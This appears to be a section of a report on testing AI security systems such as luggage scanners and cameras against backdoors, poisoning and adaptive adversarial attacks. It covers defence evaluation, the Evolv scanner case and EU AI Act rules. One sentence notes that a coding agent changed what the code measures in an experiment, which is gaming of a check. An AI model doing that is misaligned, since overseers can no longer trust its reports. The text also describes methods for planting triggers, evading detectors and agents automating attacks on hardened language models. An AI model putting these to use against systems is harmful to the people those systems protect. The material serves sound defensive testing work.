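A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a sticker. The model otherwise works normally, so an ordinary test set is very unlikely to reveal the problem.

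*BadNets* (2017) showed that attackers can corrupt a traffic-sign model through its training data. The researchers added a small image, called a trigger, to training photographs of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". They trained three models, each with a different trigger, and each misread more than 90% of stop signs that carried its trigger. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and one of the models classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used one photograph of one sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

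Buyers face this risk whenever someone else trains their model, but an attacker may also be able to plant a trigger through public data. Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that some of these addresses were on expired domains. Anyone who bought the domains could replace the pictures and control a small fraction of the dataset. The study looked for signs that someone was already doing this and found none.

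More recent research concerns object detectors, which security cameras use to find people and vehicles. *BadDet+* (2026) and *CIS-BA* (2025) both note that triggers pasted into digital images often work poorly in front of a real camera. Researchers have therefore tried physical triggers, including a particular T-shirt that makes a person detector miss its wearer. *DETOUR* (2026) uses everyday objects such as a mug. During training, the attacker inserts pictures of the mug taken from several angles, at different sizes and in different places. The trained model responds to the mug under varied conditions.

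A trigger that is an everyday object, such as a mug or T-shirt, would suit an intruder who has to walk past a camera, because it attracts less attention than a specially printed pattern. But the intruder first has to get the trigger into the training data or the model. *CIS-BA* describes research on triggers in object detectors as at an early stage.

### How reliable trigger searches are

A buyer can search a finished model for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. The usual method, trigger inversion, takes a set of clean images and looks for a single pattern p that makes the model put nearly all of them into one category, c. It searches for the p that minimises

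average of L(f(x + p), c) + λ·size(p),

where L is the loss and λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. The tester repeats this for every category. If most categories need a large pattern but "speed limit" needs only a tiny one, the model may contain a trigger. Clean models also have patterns that push many images into one category, so the tester has to compare the result with clean models of the same kind.

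Because the search favours small patterns, it can have trouble finding large triggers. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) found that some established search methods did relatively poorly against large triggers such as wave patterns.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN, a tool that searches object detectors for backdoors. ODSCAN looks for a single-colour patch that makes the detector label one kind of object as another. The planted triggers included chessboard patterns, and some triggers made the model miss every kind of object or report objects that weren't there. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, including all the poisoned ones, even with more than three times as many search steps.

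High accuracy can hide such failures. If one category in 100 has a trigger, a tool that never finds anything is still correct for the other 99. *Isolate Trigger* observes that many detection methods have high accuracy but often find only a small share of the poisoned categories. Buyers should therefore ask what share of poisoned categories a tool finds.

Newer methods do much better in their developers' own tests. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports nearly perfect results for one, DeBackdoor, on several kinds of model and attack, but also mentions attacks designed to evade trigger inversion. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) distinguished clean versions of the image model CLIP from versions poisoned with three kinds of trigger. It needs at least 1,000 images to work well, and its developers suggest using a few models known to be clean or poisoned to set the alarm threshold.

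Another approach looks for backdoors in the way fine-tuning, or further training, changed an existing model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method detected every backdoor in the study. In one test, it also flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned at a quarter of the usual rate. With a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test. A buyer would need comparable clean models to use this method, and many suppliers may not provide them.

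If a search finds a trigger that works on fresh images and has no counterpart in clean models, the buyer has good reason to reject the model. Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence that the model is clean.

### Running the tests

A tester should run these tests on a separate copy of the system, so that the bad data can't reach the one in use:

1. Trace where the data and weights came from.
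2. Add known bad data at several rates and retrain.
3. Replay slow drift over weeks or months of recorded data.
4. Compare each updated model with a frozen reference.
5. Search for triggers, including some that the tester has planted.

The tester first records who supplied each dataset and model, when, and who could have changed it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the hash. This would reveal a picture that somebody replaced after buying an expired domain, but not a file that was already poisoned when the hash was recorded. The tester also has to trace any model the supplier built on, such as the public CLIP network in the case of the X-ray model STING-BEE.

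In the second step, the tester might corrupt 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data, and measure both ordinary accuracy and how often the attack succeeds. At each rate, the tester should train another copy with the same amount of extra harmless data, as a control. Training several copies at each rate also helps, because results can vary by chance. If the attack works at 1% and an outsider can supply 5% of the data, the developer needs to limit what each source can contribute or check the data more carefully.

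For slow drift, the tester should try several growth rates and record the greatest harm an attacker could do before anyone noticed. Existing drift alarms may not help. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned continuously learning detectors for internet-connected devices and checked whether alarms about changing data coincided with the poisoned examples. When the attacker gave examples wrong labels, no alarms coincided with them. When the attacker added noise to 40% of the data, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example in one model, and one of two did in another. The test was strict because it didn't count alarms shortly after a poisoned example, which would also be useful.

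Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently on the drift detectors that accompany them. Testers should therefore attack the classifier and detector together. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) adds that a defender who waits to measure drift will always react too late to an attacker who chooses when it happens.

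Comparing an updated model with the frozen reference can reveal drift that daily alarms miss. Before deploying the update, the tester runs both models on the same stored attacks and normal events. If the update misses attacks that the reference catches, someone should examine the data that arrived since the reference was frozen. Some new attacks will get past both models, so the tester needs to add to the stored set regularly.

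A tester can measure how well a trigger search works by planting different kinds of trigger in 20 copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the search finds 12 of the 20 and never flags a clean model, and the tester initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the supplier's model contains a trigger. If the search then finds nothing in that model, the chance falls only to about 2%. Even this estimate assumes that a real attacker's trigger would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

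The operator can also screen images for triggers while the system is in use. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) does this for image models. In one test, about 49% of the triggered images it missed produced the attacker's chosen answer, compared with about 90% of those it caught. A tester should therefore count the triggered images that both get past the screening and produce the attacker's answer.

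## Testing the defences with attacks designed to break them

A program that screens images for attacks becomes another target once attackers know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. For example, the defences added to the Go program KataGo stopped the old adversaries, but new adversaries trained against those defences beat them.

A defence can stop every known attack and still leave the model making the same mistakes. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. Changing a pixel from 0.540 to 0.541 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the model looks robust. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the direction, then move the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56. The model's input jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, five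 times the change the attacker made.

According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, testing only with existing attacks is of very limited use. Researchers developed those attacks against earlier defences, and the attacks often fail against a new defence because of an error that an attacker could correct.

### Published defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The papers all argued that their defences worked even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on attack programs being unable to use the model's gradients. Athalye and colleagues beat six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set on changes to the input.

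They found three ways in which a defence can hide gradients, and a way around each:

- Rounding and JPEG compression have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. Since a compressed image looks much like the original, the substitute can simply leave the image unchanged.
- Random changes to each image give a different gradient every time. The attacker averages over many random draws, much as physical testers average over many views of an object.
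- Very long computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the long computation, or uses a substitute for it.

One paper tested five ways of processing images as defences, including JPEG compression. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had called an attack that covered more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging over those choices.

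A defence called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. An attack adapted to the defence lowered this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding made the system weaker because it hampered the attacks used to train the model.

After this, researchers began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but many of these attacks were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had all tried to test them adaptively. No single method would have broken all thirteen. The result shows that a buyer should ask who carried out the adaptive test, and whether anyone other than the developer has tried one. It doesn't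 mean that every published defence fails, because the researchers picked these thirteen to illustrate different strategies.

### An attack that takes image compression into account

JPEG compression is still a common defence because it takes little computing power and is easy to add. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in November 2026 on an AI shopping agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. The changes, up to 64 steps on a 255-step scale, are visible, but people can still recognise the product.

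With JPEG compression as a defence, the agent chose correctly on about 90% of unaltered pages. It chose correctly on 24 of 60 attacked pages (40.0%) when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and on only 5 (8.3%) when the attack took the compression into account. Even the attacker who didn't know about the defence had prepared for the compression that websites commonly apply, so that attack was not especially naive.

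Adding random noise instead gave similar results, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%. A diffusion purifier, which adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, did much better. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and with a stronger setting it fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. The stronger setting reduced accuracy on ordinary pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the normal one.

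Lin and colleagues treat these adaptive figures as upper limits, because gradients through a purifier are hard to compute and a better attack might lower the figures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes 2025 research in which the apparent robustness of such purifiers collapsed once the researchers computed the gradients correctly. However, the adaptive attacker in the shopping test could prepare the photo using the exact page that the agent would see, while a real seller may not know which four products will appear alongside theirs.

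An attacker doesn't always need to know the exact defence. In another test, the system strongly compressed photographs as a defence before a model answered questions about the text in them. The model's accuracy was 66.9% against attacks prepared for light to moderate compression, and fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for a wider range of compression levels.

### Adversarial training

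The two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest expected loss. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest adversarial loss:

min over θ of E[max over allowed changes d of L(f_θ(x + d), y)].

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers alternate between the two sides:

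1. Attack a batch of training images with a few steps of projected gradient descent on the current model.
2. Adjust the parameters so that the model does better on the attacked images.
3. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

If each attack takes seven gradient steps, training costs about eight times as much as usual.

Athalye and colleagues found that the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of small photographs correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, now lists the method's accuracy under attack as 44.04%. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the estimate by only about three percentage points, whereas accuracy fell to zero for several of the defences that hid gradients.

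The table shows RobustBench's figures as of April 2026 for small photographs in ten categories, when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Except for the undefended model, each row shows the highest-ranked entry published in the year listed.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
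| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist. Even the top model still gets about one attacked photograph in four wrong.

Adversarial training used to reduce ordinary accuracy a lot, because the model has to give up useful but fragile features. In the table, the gap in ordinary accuracy between defended and undefended models has shrunk from more than 7 percentage points to about 1. But the top defended model trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000 photographs, and the undefended model is fairly old. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison gets 0.5% of unaltered photographs wrong, compared with 6.3% for the top defended model. At a checkpoint, a gap like that could mean many more needless bag searches.

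Developers of X-ray detectors can't easily collect 300 million realistic scans. A model that learns to resist one kind of change also may not resist another. Researchers tried adversarial training on Gmail's file-type model, for instance, but it failed once the attacker changed more bytes than in training.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that developers can't choose weak ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

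- Auto-PGD with the usual loss is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD tries to cause particular wrong answers. It uses a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores, which still gives useful gradients when the model is extremely confident.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the line between two answers.
- The Square attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed when a defence hides them.

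An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is 0%, although testing with either attack alone would give 50%. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

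But a new defence may happen to resist a fixed set of attacks, because those attacks are not adapted to it. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from other attacks and reports the lowest robust accuracy known for each model. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had a robust accuracy of 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack that used a smooth substitute for part of the model lowered that to 73.10%. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers used attacks prepared on the model it was based on. A third model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly because researchers ran the Square attack from 30 random starting points.

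These differences are small for most leading models, which use adversarial training and have useful gradients. But a supplier with an unusual defence shouldn't rely on AutoAttack alone.

### Testing more sizes and kinds of change

Testing with a single limit on the size of changes can also give a misleading ranking of models, because one may do better against small changes and another against large ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the smallest change that fools the model on each image and plotting robust accuracy at every size. If four images need changes of 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps, robust accuracy is 75% at a limit of 4 steps, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10.

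Researchers measure the size of an attack's changes in four ways: the number of values changed, the sum of all changes, the length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) and the largest change to any value. One model kept 67.8% accuracy when AutoAttack could shift every value by up to 8 steps, but only 11.3% when the limit applied to the sum of all changes. A limit on the sum lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, as a small sticker might.

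Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models. When they varied how much an attack could change an image, 17 of the 20 models for small photographs moved at least five places in the ranking. A buyer therefore can't assume that the top model on a leaderboard is also the best against larger changes.

Plotting the whole curve can also save testing time. More searching can only reveal smaller successful changes, so it can only lower the curve. If a new model's curve is already below the current model's after a short test, the tester can reject the new model without running the full test. However, Scionis and colleagues' attacks all use gradients, so a defence that hides gradients can still look better than it is. Their set of attacks was also slightly weaker than AutoAttack on average at the usual limit on the largest change.

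Talluri's software also tests several kinds of change, and it measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. Luggage-scanner testers can likewise vary the number, shape and placement of metal objects, as Liu and colleagues partly did.

### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can only show that a model fails. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

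Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. If an attacker changes the image by a length d, the noisy copies move by the same amount. Most of the possible noisy images before and after a small change are the same, so the probabilities can't shift very fast. In the worst case, the leading answer's probability falls to

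Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s)

and the runner-up's rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can't change until these two are equal, which happens when d reaches the radius

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. If the vote is closer, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, R is only about 0.42.

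A radius of 1.16 protects against very little. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 0.003, less than one step on the 255-step scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3 (about 1.73), which exceeds the radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that guaranteed radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

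More noise increases s but makes the images harder to classify. More copies help only slightly, because the system has to estimate pA from the votes. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the system can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is only 1.91, and the system must run the model 100,000 times for one image.

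The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. If the scanner misses a pistol in the unaltered image, it may be guaranteed to keep missing it. The guarantee doesn't cover an extra object in the bag, a different viewing angle or a video injected in place of the camera's pictures, unless the resulting change is smaller than R.

Other methods calculate directly how far a network's outputs can move. RobustBench includes one model with such a proof. The proof shows that the model gets at least 32.24% of photographs right under any allowed attack. It gets 32.64% right under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 points. But the model gets only 44.73% of ordinary photographs right, which is too low for most uses. Proof software can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs.

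### Detectors of attacked inputs

Instead of making the model robust, a developer can add a second program that tries to recognise attacked images and reject them. The attacker then has to fool both. If c is the wrong answer the attacker wants and a(x) is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for an allowed change d that minimises

L(f(x + d), c) + λ·a(x + d),

where λ sets how much effort goes into avoiding the detector. A gradient attack can handle both parts at once.

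In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four standard detectors with attacks designed to break them, in *Learning to Verify*. Two detectors used the classifier's output scores and two used its internal activity. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier, 97% to 100% also got past the detector. Testing these detectors with attacks aimed only at the classifier could have made them look far more useful.

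Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their own detector, a second classifier, on attacks designed to fool both it and the first classifier. The detector let through 51% to 57% of attacks when they could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. In one experiment, removing this adaptive training raised the share of attacks let through from 54% to 99.8%.

The improvement did not always hold when the limit applied to the total length of the change. About 95% of attacks got past the new detector on two of the three datasets, and 38% did on the third. This may be partly because the limit of 3.0 was generous. By comparison, moving every value in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph by 8 steps is a change of length 1.7.

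The detector also rejected slightly more than 5% of unaltered images. At an airport that scans 20,000 bags a day, that rate would cause about 1,000 extra searches a day. It may be acceptable for a face check in a banking app, where the customer can try again, but allowing unlimited attempts would also let an attacker keep trying.

### Running an adaptive test

An adaptive test starts from the defence and works out how an attacker would get around it:

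1. Check that the attack works on the same model without the defence. If it doesn't, fix the attack first.
2. Write down everything the defence does to the input, the model and the answer.
3. Include all of it in the attack, with smooth substitutes for steps that have no useful gradient and averages over random choices.
4. If there is a detector, make the attack avoid it too.
5. Run several different attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail.
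6. If the developer changes the defence in response, design a new attack for the new version.

Testers shouldn't give a defence credit just for making attacks slower. As Athalye and colleagues point out, if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, the model is no more robust. A slowdown helps only if it makes the attack require more resources than the attacker in the threat model has.

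A failed attack may mean that the defence works or that the attack is faulty. The table lists signs of a faulty attack. The first five come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | More steps should help, so the longer attack is probably getting stuck |
| Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with access | An attacker with access can do everything an outsider can |
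| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | It could replace the whole image, so it should always succeed |
| Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is probably pointing the wrong way |
| A much larger limit doesn't increase success | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
| Accuracy keeps falling the longer the attack runs | The tester stopped too early |
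| The tester prepared every attack on the undefended model | Nobody has tested an attacker who knows the defence |

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its developers' own results. Attacks with full access to the model reduced its accuracy to 80%, but attacks transferred from another model reduced it to 67%.

Similar checks work for physical systems. For example, a tester simulating attacks on a luggage scanner can let the attack program cover a knife with a thick sheet of metal. If the program still can't hide the knife, either it or the simulation is probably faulty. Passing all these checks makes a test more credible but doesn't prove that no better attack exists.

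### Coding agents that break defences

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work because someone has to understand each defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a tool that searches combinations of known techniques. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

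AI agents can go further, because they can read a paper, study the code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of textbook-style defences but only 37% of those in real research code. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the textbook-style defences (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many in the real code (30% against 13%).

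The textbook set has 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The real set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues began with 211 suitable papers but couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. An agent that attacks real research code faces the same problems. Commercial code may be better documented but is usually much longer, so neither success rate predicts how often an agent would break a commercial product.

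Published scores for 2026 models are hard to find. The benchmark's results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so testers should treat 37% as a minimum.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and had them develop better ones. Against a model hardened to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, the new attacks succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The researchers argue that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

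A developer can now run such a search before paying an expert. Any successful attack shows the developer a weakness to fix. If the agent fails, the expert should still try, because agents failed on most of the real research code in 2025. A separate program should check that each altered input stays within the limit and that the complete system gets it wrong. This is needed because an agent may change what the code measures, as one did in the licence-plate experiment.

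## Judging the results and deciding on use

The person who decides whether to install a scanner or camera usually didn't run the tests and has to rely on a report. A percentage alone won't help them much, because the same scanner can look safe after a week of attacks and unsafe after two months.

### What a test report must contain

The table lists what a report needs, with entries from an imaginary test of a luggage scanner.

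| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A smuggler who owns the same scanner, can spend $10,000 and three months, and will send one bag |
| Independence | Three testers from an outside firm, paid by the airport. The manufacturer could comment on the report but not edit it |
| Time and access | Eight weeks, with a copy of the model and a scanner |
| Success against effort | The best attack hid a knife in 2 of 100 scans after one week, 11 after four weeks and 30 after eight |
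| Ordinary accuracy | The scanner missed 6 of 500 knives that nobody had tried to hide |
| False alarms | 420 of 20,000 harmless bags set off the alarm at the same setting |
| Failed attacks | Foil, and two earlier designs of printed metal object |

The success rate was still rising when the testers ran out of time, so a smuggler with three months would probably succeed more than 30% of the time. If the rate had stayed at 11% from the fourth week on, a buyer could have more confidence in it. A report that gave only the first week's result would have made the scanner look nearly safe.

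All the figures have to be measured at the alarm setting the checkpoint will use, because scanners have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as face checks.

The list of failed attacks shows the buyer what the testers tried. If none of the attacks was designed to get past the scanner's defences, the testers did not run an adaptive test. Later testers can also use the list to avoid repeating these attacks.

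Testers who try many attacks and report only the best one can also overstate its success rate by chance. Suppose they try 50 attack patterns 20 times each, and every pattern has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 89% chance that at least one pattern will succeed five or more times, giving an apparent rate of 25% or higher. The testers should therefore run the best pattern again in fresh trials and report only the results of those trials.

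A complete report could also help an attacker, so the testers can write a confidential version with the designs and a public one with everything else, including the success rates.

### Random trials and repeated attempts

Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly packed bags with knives through a scanner, and it finds every knife. If the scanner's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

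p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a scanner catches every knife in 3,000 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a scanner that missed more than that would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

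This result doesn't measure how well the scanner handles bags that a smuggler packs to fool it. A way of packing that occurs by chance in one bag in a million, like the one in the first worked example, has only a 0.3% chance of appearing among the 3,000 bags.

Physical attacks take much longer to try, so samples are usually small. If a mask fails to fool a face check in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Photographs taken seconds apart from the same position count as roughly one attempt, because they will probably all succeed or all fail.

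A low success rate also matters less if the attacker can try again. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The same figure applies to 200 attackers who each try once, so an operator who wants to keep all of them out needs a rate far below 1%.

Repeated attempts to fool a system may not be independent. If one mask in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but someone with a single mask gains nothing by trying it 200 times. Testers should report how often each object worked, as well as the average.

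### Covert tests at airports

Airport security offers a model for testing the whole checkpoint, including its staff. Undercover testers try to carry mock weapons past screeners who don't know they are being tested. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The government keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how the investigators chose the airports or how well they hid the items.

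A short test can give good grounds for rejecting a system but only weak grounds for trusting it. If the seventy attempts were typical, the true success rate was between about 88% and 99%, which is a serious problem. If every attempt had failed, the test would have shown only that the rate was below about 4%.

A covert test includes things that a laboratory test leaves out, such as an officer who ignores an alarm because the last 50 were false. It doesn't show which part of the checkpoint failed, so the operator also needs separate tests of the scanner and the staff.

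### The Evolv weapons scanner

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless items such as phones and keys. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of falsely advertising that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools were using the scanner.

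In October 2022, the scanner at a New York school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, as Gizmodo reported from the FTC's court filing. The FTC's press release doesn't define this rate. If it means the share of harmless people who set off the alarm, needless searches at a school with 1,000 students would rise from 250 to 500 each morning. At 30 seconds each, 500 searches would take more than four hours of staff time.

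In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting intended to detect more knives. The company told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts and other ways to separate harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to improve on.

The public had seen only part of the test evidence. In 2021, a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but withheld a 52-page one. The trade publication IPVM obtained the longer report after someone mistakenly released it in response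 to a records request. It showed that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and caught only 58% of knives. The FTC says that Evolv helped to draft the field test and the report, removed negative information and didn't disclose its role.

Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations and had settled without admitting wrongdoing. It also said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products, and that it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. Evolv has a point, because a case about advertising doesn't measure how well a scanner works, and no court ruled on the allegations because the case was settled. But a customer deciding whether to rely on the scanner would have needed the 58% figure. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and banned Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance or test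 results.

These were ordinary failures. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had shaped or packed a knife to exploit a weakness in the AI. If a scanner misses 42% of knives in a routine test, an attacker has little need to exploit such a weakness, so buyers should see routine test results before they pay for an adversarial test.

Evolv's scanners are still in wide use. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that one detected a student's gun at a Texas school in November 2026. One gun found or one knife missed doesn't establish a scanner's detection rate, because calculating the rate also requires the number of weapons that passed through. The Department of Homeland Security has also approved both the Express and Evolv's newer bag scanner as anti-terrorism technology, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside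 Evolv Express* (2026). That status limits a maker's legal liability, but it doesn't establish the detection rate either.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some security systems to resist attack. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, "high-risk" AI systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained models and adversarial examples.

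Article 15 was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as cameras that identify passers-by, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

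Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A police force that buys an older camera model in 2028 may therefore have no legal assurance that it can resist attacks for another two years.

Many of the systems that criminals try to fool fall outside Article 15 of the AI Act. The article covers a station camera that searches a watchlist, but not a face check that only confirms a customer is who they claim to be. Airport baggage scanners come under separate aviation security rules, and regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write those rules. Malware filters and network monitors generally don't count as high-risk.

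Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that for the systems Article 15 covers, "robustness" concerns unintentional errors and faults, while "cybersecurity" concerns deliberate interference. Machine-learning researchers, however, usually call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness". A supplier could therefore quote a good robustness figure from tests that involved no attacker.

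Nolte and colleagues also point out that the requirements apply to the whole system, whereas most research tests only the model. The Act leaves important terms undefined, including what it means to perform "consistently" over a system's "lifecycle".

Suppliers will have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they must also tell the organisations using the systems what level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect, how they measured it and which known conditions could affect it. This should give buyers a legal basis for asking suppliers about attacks.

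### Standards and American guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a law written for every kind of AI system needs detailed standards to supplement it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. The first, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), came out in July 2026. It covers how suppliers should manage quality, and a supplier could follow it without ever testing its product against attacks.

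The most important standard for adversarial testing, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. Its table of contents lists adversarial testing, resistance to poisoning, red-team tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and events that call for new tests. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives January 2027 as the publication date. A standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems is also still in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

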